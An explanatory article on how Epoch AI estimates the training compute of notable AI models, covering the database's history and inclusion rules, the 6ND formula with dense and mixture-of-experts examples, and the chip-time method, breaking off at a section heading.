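# Epoch AI's training compute estimates for notable AI models

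## The database and what its compute figures measure

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that collects data on how artificial intelligence develops. Its database, which is free to download and reuse, covers more than 3,700 machine learning models from 1950 to the present, with their developers, release dates, sizes and training data. For a little over a third of the models, it also gives training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Developers often leave this number out of their papers, so Epoch estimates it from what they do publish.

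A machine learning model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a typical training run, a computer passes examples through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with more examples, sometimes for months. Nearly all of the work consists of adding and multiplying numbers with a fractional part. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a measure of a chip's speed.

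Language models read text as tokens, which are often parts of words. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. All later training is post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

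Epoch AI's *Records*, the documentation page that defines the database's fields, uses Llama 2 70B as its running example. Meta released this language model in July 2023. It has 70 billion parameters, and training it on 2 trillion tokens took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. When the database held about 3,200 models, Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok 4 as having the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 600 times as much as Llama 2 70B. A single chip doing 10^15 operations per second would need around 16,000 years to complete Grok 4's training.

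### Why people count training compute

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, set out the reasoning for measuring compute. It names three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, more data and more compute. The first two are hard to track from year to year, but compute is a quantity, so it offers a way to measure at least one input. OpenAI also argued for counting compute model by model, because it thought the amount a developer managed to put into a single system was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Neither the speed of one chip nor the capacity of the biggest data center indicates that amount.

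Later experience has mostly supported that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* states that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. The relation holds across many models but is a weak guide to any one of them. OpenAI itself listed important results that needed very little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It estimated that the paper's training run used less than 10^19 FLOP, far below the largest runs that year.

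The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, also used training compute, attaching stricter rules to models above a set amount. *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024), a profile of Epoch's director, quotes the policy researcher Lennart Heim, who calls the database an invaluable resource for policymakers and says no other is as exhaustive or rigorous. Heim belonged to Epoch's founding group and was still affiliated with it, so his praise is not independent. But governments do use Epoch's work. A Dutch government paper on generative AI and a report commissioned by the British government both cite it.

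Training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its act, and adding more reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now gain a good deal from post-training, synthetic data and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Some of them are discussing other measures. Kaplan considers basing limits on development on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. But labs rarely publish their loss figures, as Kaplan acknowledges, and outsiders have no obvious way to reconstruct them. Outsiders have more evidence about compute, including the size of a model, the length of its training run and the number of chips the company used.

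### Where the database came from

OpenAI's 2018 analysis of about 15 systems found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. It also introduced the two estimation methods that Epoch still uses. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed efficiency, usually one third. It used both methods whenever it could, to check one against the other. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the direct count came to 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and the chip-based estimate to 5.0 × 10^17. This agreement is encouraging, but AlexNet is a small and well-described model, and OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

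Epoch grew out of an attempt to do this for far more models. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish doctoral student in Aberdeen, noticed that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. As Henshall tells it, Sevilla and a friend, Pablo Villalobos, began reading hundreds of papers in their spare time and recording how much compute and data each model used. The task was too big for two people, so Sevilla paused the doctorate and called for volunteers. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* dates the volunteer group to 2021.

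In February 2022, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a study of 123 "milestone" systems going back to 1952. They found that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before about 2010, in line with the general improvement of computer chips, and about every six months after that. They also identified a separate group of much larger models from big companies, starting in late 2015 with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. Training compute in this group doubled about every ten months.

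The six-month doubling time is longer than OpenAI's 3.4 months, largely because the two analyses chose different models. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper for general readers, concludes that analyses based on OpenAI's small sample had overstated the pace by about a factor of two. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that they picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a statistical cutoff to match. They also warned that their dataset was biased in several ways and probably contained mistakes.

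The paper drew enough attention for the volunteers to raise money from philanthropic donors, and they set up Epoch as an organization in April 2022. By the time Epoch AI opened a data hub on its website in 2024, its collection had more than 800 notable models. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the documentation covered only notable models until July 2025, when Epoch widened it to every model on file, including those gathered for side projects on biology and algorithmic progress.

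The *Records* page now lists 3,731 models, of which 1,429 (38 percent) have a training compute figure and 1,128 are marked "notable". Epoch keeps adding models, and the total was 3,545 on June 13, 2026. The latest dated figure, from an update on November 24, 2026, is "over 3,700", which is consistent with the *Records* total. Since 2024, the published total has more than quadrupled while the notable group has gained only about 300 models, so most of the growth has been outside that group.

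### How a model gets in

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets light requirements for entry: reliable documentation that the model exists and matters to machine learning, a component that learns, and an actual training run. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first machines with a neural network that learned, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it was built. Purely theoretical work on the same kind of system does not qualify, whatever its historical importance, because it did not involve training a model.

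A notable model must also have many citations, a high training cost, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a task of real interest, or comparable historical significance. Epoch's staff can add other models at their discretion. "Best performance" normally means the top result on a recognized benchmark, a standard test that different research groups use. Epoch recognizes a benchmark if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. It can make exceptions here too. For example, GraphCast, a weather forecasting model, counts as state of the art because it beat other models on a weather database that is not a benchmark.

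Two further subsets depend on compute alone. Frontier models are those that ranked near the top by training compute on the day of their release, so the threshold rises as developers train larger models. Large-scale models are those above 10^23 FLOP, a fixed threshold that some regulatory frameworks also use. Large-scale models once had their own database. A flag now replaces it and covers models that may have exceeded the threshold as well as those that certainly did.

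| Subset | Rule | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All | Documented, able to learn, actually trained | 3,731 |
| Notable | At least one notability criterion | 1,128 |
| Large-scale | Known or possible training compute of at least 10^23 FLOP | 521 |
| Frontier | Top 5 by training compute at release | 138 |

Epoch AI defines the frontier as the top 5 models on its *Records* page and on the page that hosts the interactive graph, but as the top 10 on the overview page of its documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025). An earlier copy of the graph page, from when Epoch AI counted a little over 3,500 models, also used the top 10. Epoch AI therefore seems to have narrowed the definition during 2026 without updating the overview page. The 138 models in the table come from a page that uses the narrower definition. Growth rates for "frontier models" from before and after the change may rest on different sets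 of models, so they may not be comparable.

The definition of "highly cited" also differs, with a threshold of more than 1,000 citations on the graph page and more than 5,000 on the *Inclusion* page. The lower number comes from the 2022 paper, which suggests that 5,000 is the newer rule, but Epoch has not reconciled the pages. The cost threshold is one million dollars on the graph page. On the *Inclusion* page, it is the greater of one million dollars and 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, so it rises above one million dollars once any training run costs more than 100 million dollars. Researchers who need a stable definition can download the full table and apply their own cutoff.

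Epoch's staff find models by following news coverage, company announcements and benchmark results. Epoch also runs a weekly automated web search for new releases, and it takes older entries from textbooks and literature reviews. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, with 1,801 and 536 entries respectively in June 2026. There were 215 entries of any kind from before 2010. When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch prefers to list the one that used the most compute. The database is therefore a broad but incomplete collection of prominent models. If it contains more models from one year than from another, part of the difference may be that Epoch searched more thoroughly for models from that year.

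### What counts as one operation

Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets rules for counting operations. The most consequential concerns the fused multiply-add, a step in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Epoch counts this as two FLOP because chip makers usually do the same when they advertise speeds, but some papers count it as one. For example, the paper on a version of ResNet, an image classifier, gave 11.4 billion multiply-adds for one pass through the network, which OpenAI doubled to 22.8 billion FLOP in its compute calculation. Without the doubling, the final figure would be half as large. Sevilla and colleagues found differences of similar size, up to about a factor of two, when they tried their two main estimation methods on the same models.

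For early models that ran on integer arithmetic, Epoch enters the number of integer operations in the same column, without converting it. This keeps a record going back to the 1950s on one scale, but the early figures mix two kinds of operation.

Epoch also does not adjust for precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Models from before 2019 typically trained with 32-bit numbers. Many later ones use 16-bit formats, which are coarser but let a chip do more operations per second. Epoch counts an operation as one FLOP in either case, which keeps the figures simple and close to what chip makers and researchers report. But a tenfold rise in training compute between an older and a newer model does not necessarily take ten times the chip time, energy or money, since part of the rise may come from lower-precision operations, which use less of each.

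The units can be confusing. OpenAI reported its results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done by a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a full day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Writers also use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" loosely, sometimes for an amount of work and sometimes for a speed. The 2022 dataset counted only the final training run, not all the compute used to develop a model, because developers rarely disclose how much they used on trial runs and failed attempts.

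### Three routes to a figure

If a developer states the training compute, Epoch enters that number. If not, it calculates one, either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from the chips, their speed and the training time. For a typical language model, the calculation from design and data is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Epoch prefers this method because the calculation from chips usually requires a guess about how efficiently they ran. The entry for Llama 2 70B gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from design and data and 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from chips, a difference of about 9 percent. If a developer discloses too little for either calculation, Epoch can infer a rough figure from the compute that other models needed to reach similar benchmark scores. Each entry names the method used, includes notes on the reasoning, and has a confidence label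 that indicates a rough margin of error.

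## Estimating compute from parameters and training data

Operation counting is the calculation from a model's design and training data. For a typical language model, the formula is:

C = 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processed. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) introduced this approximation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an OpenAI study of how language models improve with size, data and compute. Developers still rely on it. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses it as the standard approximation to compare more than ten open models.

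### Where the six comes from

Most of a network's parameters are weights on the connections between one layer and the next. When a token passes through, the model multiplies each weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so it takes about 2 million FLOP per token. The layer also performs a few operations on each output, but these total only thousands of FLOP, so the estimate can ignore them. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

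The backward pass works out how to adjust the weights, starting from the prediction error and moving back through the layers. At each layer, it calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, which determines how to change that weight. It also calculates how much each of the layer's inputs contributed, which the preceding layer needs for its own calculations. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, each of these two calculations takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass through the same layer. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N operations per token, and the two passes together take 6N.

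The last step is to multiply by D, the number of tokens processed in training. D is the size of the dataset times the number of epochs, where an epoch is one complete pass through the dataset. For Llama 2 70B, each token takes 140 billion FLOP in the forward pass and 280 billion in the backward pass. Multiplying the sum by 2 trillion tokens gives the 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP in Epoch's entry.

The backward pass can take more or less than twice as many operations as the forward pass. The first layer has no layer before it, so the computer can skip the calculation for its inputs. In a network whose first layer accounts for most of the operations, the backward pass takes only as many operations as the forward pass, and the multiplier falls from 6 to 4. Changing the weights also takes operations, but usually very few per example, because developers add up the adjustments from a large batch of examples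 and change the weights once per batch. With small batches, the backward pass can take three times as many operations as the forward pass, which raises the multiplier to 8.

Neither exception matters much for a large language model, which has dozens of similar layers and trains on very large batches. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, mostly on batches of 16 million tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from model training, still varies the multiplier from 5 to 8 depending on the language model's design. Compared with a fixed 6, that changes an estimate by at most a third.

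The formula counts only the arithmetic that training requires, and chips can also do more than that. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so some developers discard them and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass would bring the total to 8ND. Meta avoided this in the main part of Llama 3.1's training. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI repeated only selected steps for its model Kimi K2 (*Kimi K2*, 2025).

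### Why Epoch prefers this method

With operation counting, Epoch AI doesn't have to guess how efficiently the chips ran (their utilization), as it usually does with the hardware method. Operation counting also works for older research whose authors did not record their hardware. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in a computing journal, describes it as generally more accurate, although the hardware method can be easier for complicated architectures.

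It would be better still to measure the operations directly, which profilers (programs that monitor other software as it runs) can do in principle. Epoch AI tried several, but none measured training reliably. Some measured the forward pass well but gave wrong results once the backward pass was included. Epoch's two estimation methods agreed to within a factor of 1.7. That comparison is less direct, but it still makes a large error in the formula unlikely, at least for the kinds of models Epoch tested.

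### A dense model: Llama 3.1 405B

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token, so the formula applies directly. Meta states in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and that it pretrained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total, 3.8 × 10^25. The agreement confirms that Epoch used the right inputs, but it is weak evidence for the formula, since Meta probably used the same formula.

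Small choices about the inputs change the result by a few percent. Meta rounds the dataset to "about 15T" tokens elsewhere in the paper, which would give 3.6 × 10^25. Meta also describes a later stage of pretraining on long texts, with about 800 billion tokens, after the training on 15.6 trillion. If the 15.6 trillion does not include these tokens, they add about 5 percent.

Another choice is which parameters to include. A language model has an embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. Looking up a token's row requires no arithmetic, so these parameters add no compute to the forward pass. Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and represents each as 16,384 numbers, so the table has about 2.1 billion parameters, or 0.5 percent of the model. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the table is 6.5 percent of the model.

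At the other end of the model, an output layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, which does take arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues left all vocabulary parameters out of N. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) compares their definition with one that includes the output layer, using 16 small models. Kaplan's definition gives a total 93.5 percent lower for a model with 5 million parameters but only 8 percent lower for one with 900 million. The difference is negligible for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The definition therefore matters to researchers who fit trends to small models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) shows that changing it also changes the estimated rate at which models improve with compute.

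### A mixture-of-experts model: Kimi K2

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. Some of their layers consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing network chooses a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token in the forward or backward pass, so N must be the number of active parameters, those the model uses to process one token.

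*Kimi K2* gives the details for one such model. It has 384 experts in each mixture layer and uses 8 of them per token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Of its 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion are active. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) = 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all of Kimi K2's parameters, instead of only those active for each token, would give an estimate of 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than thirty times too high. Kimi K2 would then seem to have used two and a half times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, when it actually used about 8 percent as much.

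When Sevilla, Heim and colleagues posted a summary of *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* on a discussion forum, one reader warned that operation counts would be systematically too high for mixture-of-experts models. Epoch AI now specifies counting only the active experts.

Developers do not always publish the active parameter count, and outsiders can easily get it wrong. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts, of which 16 process each token. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article published before the technical report, estimated 50 billion active parameters. The report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion, so a compute estimate based on the earlier number would have been too low by more than half.

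The estimate of 50 billion is exactly 16/896 of 2.8 trillion, which suggests that someone multiplied the total by the share of experts in use. This method underestimates the number because every token also passes through parameters outside the routed experts, including the attention layers and any shared experts. It also gives too low a number for Kimi K2 and for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese model with a similar design.

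| Model | Total parameters | Experts chosen per token | Total × share of experts | Actual active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 8 of 256 | 21 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 8 of 384 | 22 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 16 of 896 | 50 billion | 104 billion |

### Counting layer by layer

The formula assumes that the model uses each active parameter once per token. For networks that use the same parameter many times, Epoch adds up the forward-pass operations across layers, counting about two for each connection, even when connections share a weight. It then triples the sum to include the backward pass and multiplies by the number of training examples and the number of epochs.

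The table below gives selected rows from Epoch's list of layer types. Its letters differ from Epoch's to avoid confusion with N and D above, and the attention row covers the common case where the layer's inputs and outputs have the same width.

| Layer | Parameters | FLOP in the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, *a* inputs to *b* outputs | *ab* | 2*ab* |
| Convolutional, *f* filters of size *k* × *k*, image of *h* × *w* pixels with *c* channels, step size *s* | *fk*²*c* | 2*k*²*chwf*/*s*² |
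| Simple recurrent, *a* inputs to *b* outputs | (*a* + *b*)*b* | 2(*a* + *b*)*b* per step |
| LSTM, *a* inputs to *b* outputs | 4(*a* + *b*)*b* | 8(*a* + *b*)*b* per step |
| Word embedding, vocabulary *v*, width *d* | *vd* | 0 |
| Attention, width *d*, text of *L* tokens | 4*d*² | 8*d*² + 4*Ld* per token |

The short formula is least accurate for convolutional networks, which mostly process images. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and applies the same weights at every position. Epoch AI gives the example of a hypothetical network that takes 400 by 400 pixel images with 5 channels. Its convolutional layer has 16 filters, each covering 5 by 5 pixels, and moves them two pixels at a time. The layer has only 2,000 weights but uses each of them at 40,000 positions. One forward pass therefore takes 160 million FLOP, whereas two operations per parameter would give 4,000.

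The article's table has the correct formula for this layer, but Epoch's worked example mistakenly uses the image size instead of the filter size and gets about 10^12 FLOP, which is 6,400 times too high. The article therefore estimates training compute for the whole network at 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 700 times the correct figure of about 1.1 × 10^16. No real model's entry depends on this example, but the table in Epoch AI's current documentation contains the same wrong formula, so anyone who uses it for a real image model will get a figure that is far too high.

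Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and reuse the same weights at each step. A common type, the long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, has four sets of weights. Each step still takes about two operations per parameter, so 6ND works if D counts steps rather than whole sequences. In Epoch's example, the average sequence has 20 images, so counting sequences would make the estimate for the recurrent part 20 times too low. The final layer runs only once per sequence, and Epoch counts it separately. The article's appendix on recurrent networks multiplies the forward pass by 3.5, apparently a leftover from an earlier version, while the main text uses 3, a difference of 17 percent.

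Compute estimates need no correction for dropout, a common technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training. The software usually still performs the full calculation and multiplies the unwanted results by zero.

### When attention over long texts matters

Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to others in the text. 6ND covers the attention computation that uses parameters, but it omits the direct comparisons between tokens, which use none. The number of comparisons per token grows with the context length, which is the number of tokens the model processes together.

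Kaplan and colleagues put the forward pass at 2N plus 2 × layers × context × width, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. In a standard transformer, N is about 12 × layers × width². Dividing the attention term by 2N leaves a simple fraction:

extra compute from attention ≈ context / (12 × width)

Attention adds 10 percent to the total compute when the context is 1.2 times the model's width and doubles it when the context is 12 times the width. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used contexts of 1,024 tokens and models wide enough for them to drop the attention term.

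Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. Meta did most of the training with a context of 8,192 tokens, at which attention adds about 4 percent to the short formula's result. Attention adds 10 percent at around 20,000 tokens and 67 percent at 131,072, the longest context Meta used. Meta left long texts until late in training because of this extra compute. Even if Meta had trained on all 800 billion tokens of the long-text stage at the maximum length, in addition to the original 15.6 trillion, total compute would be about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 13 percent above the short formula's result.

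Small models are narrower, so attention makes up a significant share of their compute at shorter contexts. For the 16 models in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, which range from 5 million to 900 million parameters, attention adds 10 to 21 percent to the compute estimate at a context of 2,048 tokens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that omitting the context and vocabulary terms causes systematic error for small models with long contexts.

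Attention also takes a larger share of compute in mixture-of-experts models, because routing reduces the number of active parameters without reducing the comparisons between tokens. Attention heads are the parallel units that make these comparisons, and Moonshot calculated that using 128 heads instead of 64 in Kimi K2 would increase the compute needed to run the model by 83 percent at a context of 128,000 tokens. But training used much shorter contexts. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 almost entirely with a context of 4,096 tokens, used a context of 32,000 for just 60 billion tokens of training, and then extended the limit to 128,000 with a technique called YaRN. An estimate of training compute should use the context length from training, which can be far shorter than the advertised one.

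Researchers also disagree about how to count the comparisons. The attention row in Epoch's table counts the full length of the text for each token, which gives twice Kaplan's figure. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* describes a formula from the developer DeepSeek that does the same. Kaplan's lower figure fits most language models better, because each token draws only on earlier tokens, which average about half the text. With the higher count, attention would add 8 percent for Llama 3.1 405B at 8,192 tokens.

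### Errors in the token count

A percentage error in either N or D produces the same percentage error in the compute estimate. Errors in D can be much larger than errors in N, which tend to be small for dense models and often come from rounding. For example, *UberWeb* lists 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP for Tri-7B, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens. That implies about 7.75 billion parameters, and taking the "7B" in the name literally would give a compute estimate 10 percent lower.

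Some developers disclose only that they used "trillions of tokens". Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B both fit that description and have the same nominal size, but Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion, so their training compute differs by a factor of more than seven. Specific numbers from the same developer can also conflict. The Llama 3 paper gives 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2, 10 percent below the figure in Epoch's entry.

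When a number is missing, researchers sometimes use one from a related model. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report that plots several small models by compute, assumes that Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on 36 trillion tokens, the figure reported for Qwen3. The report notes that statements about the Qwen3.5 family imply larger amounts, which its authors could not verify. For MiniCPM5 2B, it counts only 1 trillion tokens from a middle stage of training and omits the earlier pretraining. The report clearly marks both points as incomplete, but a reader who copied the numbers without the notes would probably understate the compute.

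The size of a dataset is also easy to mistake for the amount of data a model processed. The developers of Solar Open 2, a Korean model with 15 billion active parameters, started with 20 trillion tokens and selected 10 trillion for training, according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). The correct estimate for pretraining is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and using all 20 trillion tokens would double it.

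An estimate based on the size of the dataset will be too low if the model trained on the same data more than once. The dataset in Kaplan and colleagues' study had about 22 billion tokens available for training. Their standard run had 250,000 steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens. The model therefore went through the data almost six times, and the estimate would be too low by the same factor. If a paper gives the number of steps and the batch size, multiplying them is safer than relying on the dataset's size. If it gives neither these nor the number of epochs, an estimate that assumes a single pass may be seriously low.

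Developers can also repeat material by rewording it. Moonshot used a language model to rewrite some of Kimi K2's training texts so that K2 could learn the same facts from different wording. A rewritten passage takes as much compute to process as a new one of the same length, so it counts toward D even though it adds little new information.

Older papers often give the size of a dataset in words. The dataset in Kaplan's study had 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. That ratio depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Meta's tokenizer for Llama 3 averages 3.94 characters of English per token, up from 3.17 for Llama 2, so the same text yields about 20 percent fewer tokens. If someone took Kaplan's word count for a token count and also assumed a single epoch, the two errors together would make their estimate of the compute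 for a standard run too low by a factor of eight.

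## Estimating compute from chips, time and utilization

The hardware method works from the machines instead of the model. Every AI chip has a peak speed, which its manufacturer publishes, and in training it achieves only a fraction of that speed, its utilization. The total work is therefore:

C = chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Epoch AI illustrates this with iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's 2020 model ImageGPT, which learned to complete pictures. OpenAI's announcement states that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is a data center chip from NVIDIA, and a V100-day is one such chip running for one day. It can reach 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Epoch assumes a utilization of 0.3, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

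2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI disclosed the chip-days and the type of chip, but Epoch had to guess the number format and the utilization. A utilization of 0.4 would raise the estimate by a third, to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. A different number format could make the estimate several times lower.

### Chips and time

Some developers publish the chip-time directly, as OpenAI did for ImageGPT. Others give the number of chips and the duration, and the chip-time is their product, so 128 chips running for two days make 256 chip-days. Epoch's "Training time" field records only the duration, so it must be multiplied by the number of chips.

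If a developer publishes neither, Epoch looks for other public information or compares the model with typical training runs. Typical values can be far off for an individual model. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found a median training time of about 33 days in Epoch's data, which they used to date runs of unknown length. A guess of 33 days would be almost five times too long for MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for one week, and about 40 percent too short for DeepSeek-V3, which took 54 days. Cottier and colleagues put the uncertainty in their chip-hour estimates at about a factor of 3.

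Missing chip-hours could also be calculated backward, by dividing the training compute by the speed the chips achieved. Putting those chip-hours into the hardware formula just returns the original compute figure, so they can't be used to check it.

Using calendar time causes a different error. Developers often measure utilization while training is running smoothly, so multiplying that figure by the whole period from start to finish overestimates compute if training was interrupted. The cluster of 384 chips that trained BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, had one or two failures a week.

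### The chip's peak speed

Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a database of chips, takes peak speeds from manufacturers' datasheets, which often list several speeds for one chip. For example, NVIDIA's datasheet for the A100 marks some speeds with an asterisk. These speeds apply when half the weights in a calculation are zero, so that the chip can skip them. Epoch AI considers these speeds relevant only for running finished models. Using a marked speed to estimate training compute would double the estimate.

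NVIDIA sells many of its chips both as PCIe cards, which fit ordinary servers, and as SXM modules, which have faster connections to each other. Epoch recommends assuming SXM for a company's model, and notes that the choice makes little difference for the V100. For some newer chips, it changes peak performance by about 30 percent.

The chip itself is often unknown. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026), Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues searched the documentation, papers and code of about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. For more than 40 percent, they found no sign of which chips the developers had used. Epoch can sometimes infer the type from the developer and the year. Google, for example, tends to use its own chips, called TPUs.

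Epoch's 2022 guide to estimation includes a table of average chip speeds by year, drawn from 35 publications, for use as a last resort. Its 16-bit average for 2019 is 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. This is more than three times the peak of a V100, so applying it to a count of V100s would overestimate compute by the same factor. It is also higher than the peak of the A100, which came out a year later. The table may treat boards with several chips as single chips.

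### Number formats

A computer stores a number with a fractional part as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a series of digits. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Chips calculate faster with shorter formats, so each format has its own peak speed.

Of the two 16-bit formats, FP16 has five exponent bits and BF16 has eight, as many as FP32, so BF16 can represent much larger and smaller numbers. According to *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), teams that trained large language models found BF16 much more stable. Confusing the two rarely affects a compute estimate, because recent NVIDIA chips run both at the same speed, but confusing 16-bit with 32-bit training can change the estimate a great deal.

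MedBERT's developers trained it on one V100 for a week, but their paper does not give the number format or mention whether they used tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply blocks of 16-bit numbers at high speed. Epoch AI estimates that these unknowns could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4. A week's training comes to 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP with tensor cores and a utilization of 0.3, or 5.7 × 10^18 FLOP at a quarter of that speed.

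When the format is unknown, Epoch AI follows a fixed procedure:

1. If the paper or its code reveals the format, use the chip's peak speed for that format.
2. If not, and the chip has tensor cores that would speed up training, use their 16-bit peak.
3. If it has none but runs faster with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, use that peak for models published after June 22, 2017, when software began to support such training.
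4. In all other cases, use the 32-bit peak.

For MedBERT, this procedure would select the higher result. The procedure probably overestimates the compute of many academic models, because a chip's fastest mode is not always easy to use. Tensor cores work best when certain dimensions of the network are multiples of 8, and Epoch's 2022 guide advised against assuming that a network met such conditions. Epoch also asked a few doctoral students how they trained their models, and most had not tried to optimize the run.

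The procedure also poorly suits models from before 2019, which were usually trained in 32-bit precision, because it would assign 16-bit tensor-core speed to a 2018 model trained on V100s. In the guide's table for 2018, the average 16-bit speed is almost 12 times the average 32-bit speed.

### Finding the format automatically

Epoch uses a language model to identify the number formats used in training, because this information is often somewhere in a long report or a code repository. *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes the method. A script scans the report and the code for terms such as "fp16" or "mixed_precision" and copies 3,000 characters on either side of each match. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extracts any evidence about the format from these passages, then compares the evidence from all sources and assigns a label. Reports take priority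 over code because developers may have changed the code since training.

To test the script, Epoch's staff labeled 194 cases by hand and found 8 errors. Epoch AI's documentation lists nearly the same error rate, 4 percent on 192 models. Most of the errors occurred when the format had to be inferred from context, and in some of them GPT-4.1 gave a definite answer based on weak evidence.

Although the error rate is low, the script found a format for only 272 of 837 notable models. For the other two thirds, an estimate from hardware still depends on the fixed procedure. These include many prominent recent models, whose developers publish fewer technical details.

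Epoch never assumes FP8 when a model's training precision is undisclosed, so it treats a model with undisclosed 8-bit training as a 16-bit one. This will matter more as 8-bit training spreads. FP16 and BF16 each took about three years to reach half of new models. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could become standard around 2028.

Using a chip's 16-bit peak speed to estimate the compute of an 8-bit training run may be the safer error. In theory, 8-bit numbers double a chip's speed, but NVIDIA measured a gain of only about a third when it trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its GB200 chips. If an estimator assumes the same utilization for both formats, then by NVIDIA's measurements the 16-bit peak would give a result about 25 percent too low, and the 8-bit peak would give one about 50 percent too high.

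### Why chips fall short of their peak

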